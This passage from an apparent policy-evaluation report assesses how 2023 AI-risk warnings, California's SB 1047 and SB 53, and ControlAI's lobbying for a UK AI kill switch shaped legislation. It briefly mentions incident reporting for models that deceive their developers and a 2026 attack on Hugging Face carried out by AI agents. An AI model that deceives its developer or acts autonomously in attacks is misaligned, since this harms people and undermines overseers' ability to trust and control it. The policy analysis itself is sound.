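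The extinction statement cannot have caused the government to commit the £100 million, which it had announced 36 days earlier. Hogarth's essay came out 11 days before the announcement, so it could have influenced the decision, but 11 days is very little time to find £100 million, and a taskforce promised in March would have needed a budget anyway. The pause letter came out a few weeks before the essay, but the same objection applies.

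### The same money for a different purpose

The warnings may still have affected how the taskforce spent its money. Two government announcements, from April and June, make it possible to check this.

The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, from 24 April, describes a fund for "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement", with the first pilots in public services due within six months. The word "safe" appears throughout, and Donelan said the taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability so that the public and businesses would trust AI enough to adopt it. This kind of safety, such as stopping a hospital chatbot from inventing drug doses, has little to do with preventing the loss of control of a superhuman machine.

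The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, from 18 June, covers the same taskforce and £100 million. By then the taskforce's main job for the coming months was "cutting-edge safety research" ahead of the summit, and it was also to inform work on international guardrails. The announcement still mentions national capability and better public services, but further down. In September the government renamed the taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce.

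This was a policy change, since it redirected a budget, but a smaller one than advocates sometimes describe. Hogarth tweeted that £100 million was the largest amount any state had ever committed to AI safety. Ministers had already committed that money to something else, so it would be wrong to credit the warnings with £100 million of new spending.

Much of the turn also seems to have happened before the extinction statement came out. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), on 24 May, six days before the statement, Sunak and the laboratory heads discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", and the taskforce was to develop approaches to AI safety that would inform international ones. The timing fits the pause letter and Hogarth's essay better, but it also fits several other events of that spring.

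Hogarth's essay may also have had influence by getting him appointed as chair, which put someone who had publicly called for the race to slow down in charge of the money. The search for a chair was still open on 24 April, so the essay could have affected the choice. It was also prominent, and a note on a LessWrong copy, also titled *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023), describes it as apparently the most read story on the newspaper's website.

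In its announcement, the government cited Hogarth's record as an entrepreneur and investor and the annual *State of AI* report, which he had co-written since 2018, as its reasons for choosing him. It didn't mention the essay, but this is little evidence that the essay played no part, because a government trying to attract AI companies would be unlikely to publicise that its new chair wanted them to slow down. Ministers may also have already turned towards safety and then looked for a chair who suited them. A dated shortlist could show which came first.

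### What the people involved said

The most quoted evidence of the extinction statement's influence comes from TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Two people with knowledge of the Downing Street meeting said that Sunak surprised the three executives by asking about risks and why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

This can't be quite right, because the meeting took place on 24 May and the Center for AI Safety didn't publish the statement until 30 May. Sunak may have seen or heard about it early, since someone must have been collecting signatures by then, and in that case it could have influenced the meeting. But the sources, whose account appeared some 20 months later, may instead have misremembered the order of events. If they did, their account is no longer good evidence that the statement had an influence, and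 it is the best evidence available.

The same uncertainty applies to the summit. According to TIME, Sunak invited the executives to the summit at that meeting, which would mean it was planned before the statement was published. The government's note from that day does not mention a summit, though it calls Britain "well placed to lead the international discussion".

Sunak's public remarks are better evidence in one respect, because he made them at the time. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* reported that he had shared the extinction statement and replied that the government was "looking very carefully at this". On 12 June he told a technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us" about risks, including the most extreme, and that leading on AI therefore meant leading on AI safety. He did give the warnings as a reason, but he credited the scientists rather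 than a document, and one of the most famous of them, Geoffrey Hinton, had left Google at the start of May to speak freely about the dangers. Sunak was also about to host a summit, so he had an obvious motive to quote eminent people who thought it was necessary.

Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's research agency ARIA and had been advising Sunak on the taskforce since April, gave a different impression. In June he told a conference of effective altruists, whose movement funds much of AI safety research, that most people in policy were not familiar with the arguments about risk, and that hyping apocalyptic risks did not usually work on policymakers. He doesn't seem to have thought that the letters had won over Whitehall by then. However, he was urging his audience to come and work in government, so he had a reason to say that it needed them.

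Hogarth credited Sunak's "bold vision" on the day of his appointment, but any new appointee would have said something similar. His appeal later that month for AI researchers to join the taskforce is more informative, because he cited the extinction statement in it. This is a documented use of the statement to persuade others, though the government had already decided what the taskforce was for.

All three men come second on the Founders Pledge ranking of witnesses, but the most useful witness may be Haydn Belfield, who was not present for the decision. He worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and identified as an effective altruist, so he had good reason to claim a victory. Instead, he said that groups like his had been petitioning the government for years and that he wasn't sure they had got any better at it. "I just think the world's gotten worse," he said. People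 seldom play down their own side's success unless they believe what they are saying.

Critics of effective altruism were much more willing to credit it with influence, because they were accusing it of capturing British policy. A government spokesperson disputed that it had such influence. Both positions are unsurprising, and an evaluator should give them little weight, along with hearsay from sympathisers. One person who works on AI communications had asked people in Washington what raised political interest in AI safety, and they overwhelmingly named the extinction statement. The same person had heard that Hogarth's essay may have done something similar in Britain. It would help to know who told them this.

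### Why Britain acted

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the most obvious alternative to the letters as an explanation for the government's turn to AI safety. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, traces the opportunity for AI safety policy to that release, and says policy organisations then worked hard to use it. It is hard to argue that any of the three warnings would have reached a prime minister without ChatGPT.

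But ChatGPT explains why the government paid attention to AI better than it explains what the government did. Its first visible effect on policy was the promise in March to build national capability. GPT-4 had been out for two weeks when the white paper recommended light regulation. Something else has to account for the turn towards safety between then and late May, and the timing of the warnings fits. In *Is the government's approach to AI hardening?*, Hayward (2023) mentioned both the scientists' "apocalyptic warnings" and the public panic about ChatGPT when he described the shift, and it is probably impossible to separate the two influences any further.

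Other governments saw the same letters and chatbots but did not all respond the same way. By late 2024, Leicht thought that the French government had made interfering with safety efforts a central priority. The warnings alone were therefore not sufficient, and something about Britain must be part of the explanation.

Sunak's wish for Britain to have a role in governing AI is a plausible explanation for the government's turn to AI safety. Before his trip to Washington in June, he reportedly planned to propose a global AI watchdog based in London, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (Improve the News, *Britain to Host First Global AI Safety Summit*). In *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, Sanchez Graells (2023) describes a pitch for Britain as a hub with rules less "draconian" than the EU's but stricter than America's, and doubts that the white paper's approach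 could be called strict. When the summit came, Chris Smyth of The Times wrote that Sunak had three aims for it, only one of which had much to do with AI (quoted in The Week, *Will Rishi Sunak's AI summit be a success?*).

This ambition could easily have produced an AI summit without any letters, but not necessarily one about safety. Two years later President Macron also wanted a national role in AI, and the summit he hosted in Paris was mostly about opportunity. The warnings gave Sunak a subject on which Britain could lead without owning the largest AI companies, and the people who issued them gained a head of government who wanted to put the warnings to use.

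The laboratories' lobbying is harder to treat as a separate cause. Altman had asked the US Senate for regulation in mid-May, according to Verdict's timeline of the year. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that the 350 or more people who signed the extinction statement included top executives of three leading AI companies. The executives' signatures were surely a large part of why the statement made the news. An evaluator cannot separate the statement's influence from the laboratories' influence, because the laboratories exercised some of theirs through the statement.

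If TIME's sources are right, Sunak surprised the laboratories by raising the subject of risk that day, so they did not push it on him. The outcome still suited them well, since they promised early access to their models and he imposed no rules. But they refused when the government asked for the models' weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and a company's most valuable property. Officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake.

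Think tanks also advised the government less publicly. In July the Centre for Long-Term Resilience presented a paper on regulating the most advanced models to Sunak's AI advisers, and it later arranged for Whittlestone to spend a day a week in the technology department. Both came after the government's turn in May and June, so they could have affected the summit's agenda but not the decision to hold it. Work by the same people in earlier years may have made officials more willing to listen, which is the gradual influence Weiss described.

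So many causes pushed in the same direction that removing any one text would probably have changed little. Britain would have had its taskforce anyway, and very probably some kind of international AI event. But without any of that spring's public warnings, including those from Hinton and the laboratory heads, it is quite hard to see why the event would have been about catastrophic risk, or why the taskforce would have spent its first months on safety research. Together, the warnings probably deserve substantial credit for that change of direction. The extinction statement probably deserves less credit than its fame suggests, because it came last.

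### What the letters asked for

No AI lab paused training as the pause letter had asked. The letter also made a longer list of requests to governments, and Britain's record on these was mixed at best by the end of 2023.

| Request in the pause letter | What Britain had done by the end of 2023 |
|---|---|
| A moratorium, if laboratories would not pause | Nothing |
| New regulators dedicated to AI | An institute that could not compel companies to do anything |
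| Independent audits and certification | Voluntary tests by the institute, without certification |
| Legal liability for harm caused by AI | No new law |
| Public funding for technical safety research | The taskforce's money, in part |

A week before the summit, Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", the New Statesman reported, and his strategy was still to attract AI companies with light rules and government investment.

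The one clear match is public money for safety research, an idea too common to trace to a particular source. Neither the pause letter nor the extinction statement proposed a summit or a government testing laboratory. According to a column reposted by Today in the Markets, Hogarth's essay urged legislators to question laboratory leaders under oath and called for an international research agency modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but neither happened in Britain. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) also lists more work on alignment and an openness to government oversight among his requests. These are closer to what followed, but much vaguer.

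Some advocates use the rule of thumb that if an article is very widely read and its suggestions are then carried out, it probably deserves some of the credit. Hogarth's essay was very widely read, but its suggestions were mostly not carried out. Any influence it had seems to have come more from spreading alarm, and perhaps from making Hogarth an obvious choice for a job, than from its proposals.

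The summit produced more agreement than obligation. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill counts the attendance of US Vice President Kamala Harris and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen among its successes. The governments present, including China's, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI. AI companies also agreed to give governments early access to their systems, though Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, found the agreement light on detail. Sunak had already claimed in June to have secured much the same promise.

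The summit did not create the AI Safety Institute either, although the institute is sometimes listed among its results. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, told a House of Lords committee that Sunak had announced the institute on 26 October, six days before the delegates met, and described it as a more permanent form of the taskforce. The institute therefore grew out of a taskforce that ministers had promised in March as a way to build British AI, though its purpose changed along the way.

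### What was left by 2026

The change of purpose would matter much less if it had ended when Sunak lost office in July 2024. The institute has now remained in place through two changes of prime minister and one change of governing party. The Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and moved its emphasis towards crime and national security, but its staff continued to test advanced models.

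The institute had tested 16 models by early 2025, at least three of them before release, and TIME put its budget at about ten times that of its American counterpart. Its testers worked through the companies' own computers, so as a compromise the companies agreed not to keep logs of the tests and the testers did not type in classified information. They might ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one, reasoning that a model able to give expert help with the first could do so with the second.

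In July 2026, days after Andy Burnham became prime minister, Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) reported in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that the institute had been the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models. This access is strong evidence of lasting implementation, since Anthropic had no legal duty to grant it. They also write that an AI assurance industry of more than 12,500 people has "spun up around" the institute. Some of those jobs would surely exist without the institute, because companies that sell AI have their own reasons to get their products checked.

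It is less clear that the institute has made AI safer. In early 2025 it often disclosed neither its results nor whether companies had acted on them, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, said the science of testing was not strong enough to rule out all risks. Companies still gave it access voluntarily, and Labour had yet to introduce the binding rules it had promised for the most powerful models. On Knott and Wildavsky's ladder, the institute has reached implementation but has not been shown to have had an impact.

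How much credit the 2023 warnings deserve also depends on when Britain would have built such a body without them. Leicht suspects that AI would eventually have drawn some of the attention that advocates won, as it caused more visible harm. A British government might have set up a testing team in 2026 because of Mythos alone. If so, the warnings brought the institute forward by two or three years. That is still valuable, because the institute had existed for over two years and could test Mythos straight away, which a new team could not have done.

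The summits have also continued, but their purpose has changed. Seoul hosted one in 2024, Paris in 2025 and Delhi in 2026, and hosts are arranged through 2028. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) find in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that the series still relies on informal arrangements, an improvised secretariat and each host's preferred agenda, and that this limits its long-term effect on policy. They want separate technical meetings, so that larger public events do not crowd out work on the most advanced models. Bengio, who signed the pause letter, is a co-author.

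Leicht argues that the institutes succeeded because founding one provokes much less organised opposition than passing a regulation. The British institute also had staff and a budget from the start, and a minister who closed it in 2026 would have given up an early look at Mythos. Safety had no such protection at the summits, so Macron could displace it just by choosing a different theme.

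## California's AI safety law and the expert report that preceded it

Leicht cites SB 1047, a California bill on the most powerful AI models, as an example of the opposition that regulation can provoke. Safety advocates sponsored it, the state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same state senator. Between the veto and the signing, experts whom Newsom had asked for advice published a report, and most of the people involved then described the law as a result of it.

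This case ended in a new law, unlike Vance's reading of *AI 2027*. The failed bill, the report and the law are all public, so an evaluator can compare them provision by provision.

### From one bill to the next

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047. In California, outside groups can co-sponsor a bill, and they often help write it. This bill's co-sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent these models from causing disasters, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Gluck (2024) reported in *California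 Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* that OpenAI and many people in Silicon Valley opposed the bill.

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected mainly that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models became just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. The same day, he announced that leaders in the field would help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

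Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment led the expert group. It published a draft on 18 March 2025, received more than 60 sets of comments, and issued the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), on 17 June. The experts wrote that they were not arguing for or against any particular bill.

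Wiener had already introduced SB 53 in January. In early March it contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)*. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) described the same two parts in April. On 9 July, 22 days after the final report, Wiener announced amendments that added safety plans and other transparency rules. He narrowed the bill in early September.

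The Senate had passed the early version 37 to 0. It approved the final version 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

### The three texts compared

The last column of the table shows which of the three texts was the first to include what ended up in SB 53.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Expert report (June 2025) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | First appears in |
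|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required before training | Recommends openness about safety practices | Large developers must publish a plan and follow it | SB 1047 |
| Public report on each new model | None; a statement to the attorney general | Recommends openness about testing before release | Required; large developers must summarise their risk assessments | Report |
| Incident reports from developers | Within 72 hours | Recommends making them mandatory | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | SB 1047 |
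| Incident reports from the public | None | Recommends voluntary reports from users | The state must accept them | Report |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Recommends it; leaves open who should qualify | Mainly employees who work on the risk of critical incidents | SB 1047 |
| Third-party audits | Every year from 2026 | Recommends independent evaluation, with legal protection for evaluators | None; developers disclose how far they used outside evaluators | Dropped |
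| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; no release at unreasonable risk | No recommendation | None | Dropped |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | No recommendation | None | Dropped |
| Maximum fine | For harmful violations, 10% of the cost of the training computation, then 30% | No recommendation | $1 million per violation | SB 53 |
| Updates to the definitions | An agency decides, with a new board's approval | Recommends flexible thresholds and criteria for choosing them | A department advises the legislature, using similar criteria | Criteria from the report |
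| Minimum size of company | None | Advises against general tests of company size | $500 million in annual revenue for the main duties | SB 53 |
| CalCompute | Yes | No recommendation | Yes, if the state funds it | SB 1047 |

Most of the main duties in SB 53, and some of its wording, were already in SB 1047. Both texts define the safety plan as "documented technical and organizational protocols". Both give a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its plan, and both entitle an anonymous whistleblower to monthly updates on the company's investigation. The legislature had passed SB 1047 nearly ten months before the final report came out.

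The shared threshold of 10^26 operations is weaker evidence of copying, because Biden's 2023 executive order had used it too.

The clearest trace of the report is in a minor part of the law. Bommasani and colleagues advised policymakers to consider three things when choosing a threshold: how early a developer can tell that the rules apply to it, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. The law (GovBuddy, *SB 53*) requires California's Department of Technology to consider nearly the same three things, in the same order, when it recommends new definitions, and it uses the report's term "external verifiability". This match passes a smoking-gun test, but it proves only that the report influenced how a department prepares its advice.

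Several of the legislature's findings, which open the law and impose no duties, also repeat the report's key principles almost word for word. The report named "whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as key instruments for transparency. The corresponding finding in SB 53 omits third-party evaluations from that list.

SB 53 also goes against the report in places. Bommasani and colleagues cautioned against thresholds based on a company's overall size, because a small company can build an influential and risky model, as DeepSeek had shown. SB 53 exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from publishing a safety plan, however dangerous their models are.

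The law Newsom later signed also casts doubt on his explanation for vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. He had objected that the bill covered only the largest models, but the new law kept the computing threshold and reserved its main duties for companies with large revenues. He may have minded narrow coverage less when the duties were lighter, but it seems unlikely that coverage decided the veto.

### Who credited what

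In its signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the Office of the Governor of California says the law builds on the report's recommendations. The announcement does not mention SB 1047 or the groups that sponsored the two bills.

In the same announcement, Wiener thanked Newsom for convening the experts and helping to refine SB 53. His office had already written in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* that the bill "enacts recommendations" of the group. Wiener's tone had been quite different on the day Newsom vetoed SB 1047. In a joint release with that bill's three sponsors, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024), he called it "patently absurd" to imply that SB 1047 had no basis in empirical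 evidence, and said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the bill.

Two of the groups behind SB 1047 also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project. One of them, Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice, announced that the July amendments would codify the experts' recommendations. This is weaker evidence of the experts' influence than it may seem, even though an advocacy group was crediting somebody else, because the advocates still needed Newsom's signature in July and praising his experts was a simple way to make it easier for him to sign.

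The three experts who led the group claimed the least influence over the law, writing that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report. Their modesty is believable because they had a reason to claim more, although they had also promised not to take sides on any bill.

The companies' positions are easier to establish than their reasons. In September 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade association opposed the bill unless it was amended. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. Anthropic had called SB 1047 good on balance, so its support for SB 53 does not show that it needed a weaker bill in order to give its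 support.

### Content, cover or concessions

The safety plans and developers' incident reports at the core of SB 53 were already in SB 1047, the advocates' earlier bill, so their presence in the law is not evidence that the report supplied them. The amendments that followed the report did add a few ideas that were not in the earlier bill, such as a channel for the public to report incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traces that channel directly to the report, which recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users.

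Newsom commissioned the report because of SB 1047, and the report mentions that the bill aimed partly to make safety practices more transparent. Yoshua Bengio, who had supported the bill, reviewed the draft. Some of what SB 53 took from the report may therefore have come originally from the advocates.

The dates fit better with the idea that the report made provisions advocates had already drafted easier to defend politically. Wiener's old bill contained a safety-plan requirement, so he had the text in January 2025, but he didn't add it to SB 53 until three weeks after the experts had finished. He had said on the day of the veto that he looked forward to working with them. Newsom had demanded rules based on science, and after the report he could sign a bill without appearing to reverse himself.

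The report probably did more than justify a decision already made, though this case resembles the symbolic use of research. Newsom had not decided to sign anything when he asked for the report. The experts also recommended transparency but not liability or a shutdown requirement, which made a transparency law the obvious compromise.

The report may also have made the danger look more serious. Bommasani and colleagues described how the evidence had grown since the veto, including that OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a test and that Anthropic had added stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The legislature cited the report and testimony at its own hearings as reflecting these advances. But the companies had published most of this evidence themselves, so legislators could have learned of it without the report.

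The remaining explanation is that industry's acceptance of a weaker bill decided the matter. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* takes roughly this view, and the committee's analysis supports part of it. Wiener made these changes, among others, between July and September to address opponents' concerns:

- He removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
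- He raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.
- He cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.
- He took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.
- He made companies' assessments of the risks from their internal use of models confidential.

The audits are the most informative item because opponents got them removed even though the experts and the advocates both wanted independent checks on developers. The report's backing was not enough to keep a provision that companies disliked, which suggests that the report mattered more as a reason to pass some law than as a guide to its contents.

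Nobody outside the negotiations can say which company or official asked for each cut. According to a CalMatters hearing transcript, a witness told legislators that the final amendments came from talks with the governor's administration and other interested parties. The San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that Wiener could not recall the details when asked soon afterwards about the reasons for late changes. His office would not name the people involved.

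However, several trade groups still opposed SB 53 in September, so industry as a whole never accepted it. The bargaining that month also came too late to explain the law's basic design, because the July version was already what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called a "light-touch" bill focused on transparency. Wiener may have designed it that way because he feared a second veto. If so, the companies influenced SB 53 by defeating SB 1047, before anyone negotiated over the new text.

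The three explanations are compatible, and each accounts for a different part of the result. The advocates' failed bill supplied most of the law's duties. The report supplied a few provisions and some of the wording, and probably contributed much to Newsom's willingness to sign. Opposition from companies limited how far the law could go. The report clearly reached adoption on Knott and Wildavsky's ladder, but California might have passed a similar law without it, perhaps a year or two later, because Newsom had already promised in his veto message to keep working on legislation.

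This doesn't show what an unsolicited report can achieve, because Newsom chose the experts, set their subject and had publicly tied his next decision to the kind of evidence they would provide. Few think tanks publish for a reader who has made such a commitment.

### How to score a failed bill

An evaluator in October 2024 would have recorded that SB 1047 had changed no law. The sponsors said in their joint release that the bill had inspired a national movement, but that is hard to test, and groups often make such claims after losing a campaign. Leicht wrote two months later that the bill's opponents would be more effective next time because they now knew one another and knew which arguments to use.

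The evaluator could still have recorded Newsom's request for the expert report as a concrete result. He made it because of SB 1047, so the bill deserves most of the credit for that small decision. The evaluator could also have noted that the state chamber of commerce, which opposed the bill, welcomed the veto but expected more work on new standards in 2025 (CalChamber, 2024).

A sensible score would have included the chance of a later law. Suppose, for illustration, that the evaluator expected any later law to be worth a quarter as much as SB 1047. Suppose she also put the chance of one within two years at 40%, but thought it would have been 10% if nobody had introduced SB 1047. The failed bill would then have raised the chance by 30 percentage points, which would be worth 7.5% as much as SB 1047 becoming law.

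Once SB 53 passed, her 40% estimate became 100%. If she kept her other estimates, the failed bill would now be worth 90% of a quarter, or 22.5%, of a complete victory. Its score would have tripled, although its sponsors' work in 2024 had not changed. She should probably raise her 10% as well, since the law's passage suggests that conditions were more favourable than she had thought. Bommasani and colleagues noted that New York and Illinois were considering similar bills, so a transparency law may have been likely somewhere even without SB 1047.

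Leicht's pessimism holds up fairly well, even though a law passed. The opposition won large concessions, and his doubts were about comprehensive legislation, which SB 53 is not. The three texts don't show whether SB 1047 delayed progress or helped it. It may have delayed progress if a modest bill could have passed in 2024, before the opponents had organised, but it may also have helped, because a strict bill can make the next one look moderate.

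An evaluator should at least avoid counting the same provisions twice. A funder that records SB 1047 as a partial success and SB 53 as a full one counts the safety plans twice, because they were in both bills. The evaluator could instead credit the 2024 campaign with its share of the provisions that survived into SB 53, and record the audits, the duty of care and the shutdown requirement as losses.

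### The law in 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but the public cannot see much of what companies do under it. Incident reports, whistleblower reports and companies' assessments of the risks from internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The first official summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027. For now, outsiders can judge the law mainly by the documents companies publish.

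Those documents are weak evidence that the law has changed anything. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The law also requires a report on each model, but a company can meet that requirement with a system card, which OpenAI and Anthropic published before the law existed. Better evidence would be a framework from a company that had never published one, or system cards that became more detailed in 2026.

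The law's main addition is a possible fine for large developers that break their own published promises. Only the attorney general can sue, and the maximum fine per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the revenue threshold. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The change in what counts as an incident may matter more. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to report a model acting without a user's request if this demonstrably increased the risk of a disaster. SB 53 mostly requires reports only after death, injury or catastrophic harm, with an exception for some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face that Kokotajlo described to the Senate would probably have met SB 1047's definition, but it probably falls outside SB 53's unless the agents also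 deceived their developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

Federal action is a bigger threat to the law than the companies' behaviour. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. But neither the Justice Department's task force nor the White House's request for a national standard cancels a state law by itself, and when advocates wrote to the Senate in September 2026, Congress had not yet decided whether to override such laws.

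Federal replacement of SB 53 would not necessarily be a defeat for its advocates. The law lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The sponsors could claim some credit for a much larger policy if Congress adopted the same duties nationally. But if Congress only barred states from regulating, they could take credit for little more than the time SB 53 had been in force.

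## A campaign to brief British lawmakers on extinction risk

ControlAI campaigns to prevent superintelligence (AI more capable than any human). It had no contacts in the British Parliament when it began approaching lawmakers in December 2024, whereas the sponsors of California's two bills had a senator willing to write them. ControlAI's campaign is unusually easy to study because its staff count their meetings and signatures and two sympathisers have compared the results with those of other campaigns.

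### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI's staff write to lawmakers they have never met and ask to brief them. At the briefing, they explain why some scientists think superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask the lawmaker to sign a statement. They hope the lawmaker will then comment publicly and act in Parliament. Some lawmakers assume that engineers programmed everything an AI system does, so the staff explain that companies train these systems instead of writing them line by line. The staff found that a lawmaker's professional background mattered more than party, though they had expected the parties to differ.

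By 5 May 2026, about three full-time staff had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 lawmakers had signed. These figures appear in an assessment by lgonza and a co-author, both members of Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI. Of the signatories, 32 sat in the devolved legislatures and 93 at Westminster. The Westminster signatories were split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, so roughly 46 of the 650 MPs had signed.

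Lawmakers who sign the statement acknowledge that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They also agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and call on Britain to deliver the binding regulation it has promised for the most powerful AI. ControlAI wants much more, including an independent regulator, licences for training any model with more than 10^25 operations, and a ban on superintelligence. The statement mentions extinction only as a concern raised by others, and a Labour MP could sign it without asking for any policy her party had not already promised.

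About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI's staff without already supporting the campaign went on to sign. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce no more than about 78 signatures, so dozens of signatories must have signed without being persuaded in a meeting. lgonza estimates that emails from ControlAI's supporters account for only five to ten of those signatories.

This is a high success rate for a cold approach, but it doesn't measure persuasion. Lawmakers who accept a meeting about extinction are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore the email, and some would have signed if ControlAI had just sent them the text. Nobody can say how many without a comparison group. In the American trials that had one, lobbyists' briefings had no detectable effect.

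lgonza also credits the campaign with two House of Lords debates. One was presumably the debate of 29 January 2026 on an international moratorium on superintelligence, which Lord Hunt of Kings Heath prompted. Hunt suggested following the example of the Warnock committee, whose 1984 report led to Britain's law on embryo research. The Liberal Democrat peer Clement-Jones (2026), in *Superintelligent AI*, replied that a Lords committee had recommended the same approach to AI eight years earlier, without success. ControlAI may have helped to bring about the debate, but some peers had wanted AI rules long before they heard from it.

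### The kill switch amendment

On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled amendment NC12 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that updates the security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres. Seven Labour MPs, two Conservatives, one Plaid Cymru MP and one independent added their names.

ControlAI says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with Sobel on the proposal, Computer Weekly reported that it backed him, and Sobel has written that he joined its coalition of lawmakers. He has a degree in information systems and might have taken up the subject anyway, but ControlAI probably deserves much of the credit for the amendment's existence.

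Under *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026), ministers could have made regulations letting the Secretary of State shut down data centres or the AI systems in them. The Secretary of State would first have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Somebody or something had compromised an important network.
- An AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise.
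- The compromise carried a reasonable likelihood of catastrophe, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life.

The regulations would also have required data centres to install the necessary equipment and rehearse for emergencies. After a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have had seven days to report to Parliament.

In a debate on 2 June, Sobel told MPs that the switch would cover AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres (Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026)). His text fits cyberattacks much better, because it covers an AI system only if somebody has made it available to essential services or to a substantial number of people in Britain. On a strict reading, it would not have covered a model that went out of control while its developer was still training it.

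The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June, along with many other amendments. According to Hansard (2026), the Labour MP Melanie Ward argued that Britain needed to be able to switch off dangerous systems and currently could not. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already let the Secretary of State give orders to regulated organisations if a threat to their networks put national security at risk. He said such an order could require an organisation "to cease using and isolate an AI model". Sobel asked for a meeting, and nobody put NC12 to a vote.

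NC12 would almost certainly have lost a vote. MPs rejected all three of the other amendments they voted on that day, the closest by 162 to 246, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records. Narayan's answer was probably the most concrete result of NC12. British courts can consult a minister's statement to Parliament when the wording of a law is ambiguous, so his reading of the power could matter if a company challenges an order to isolate a model.

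Over the summer, in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel urged the Lords to take up the kill switch. He also said he would table a bill in September to ban the development of superintelligence in Britain. Peers did call for a kill switch at the start of September, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* and Kelly (2026) in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

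The government rejected the idea within days. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). In June the government had objected that it already had the power it needed. By September it doubted that a kill switch would work, and collecting more signatures would not address either objection.

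### The promised law

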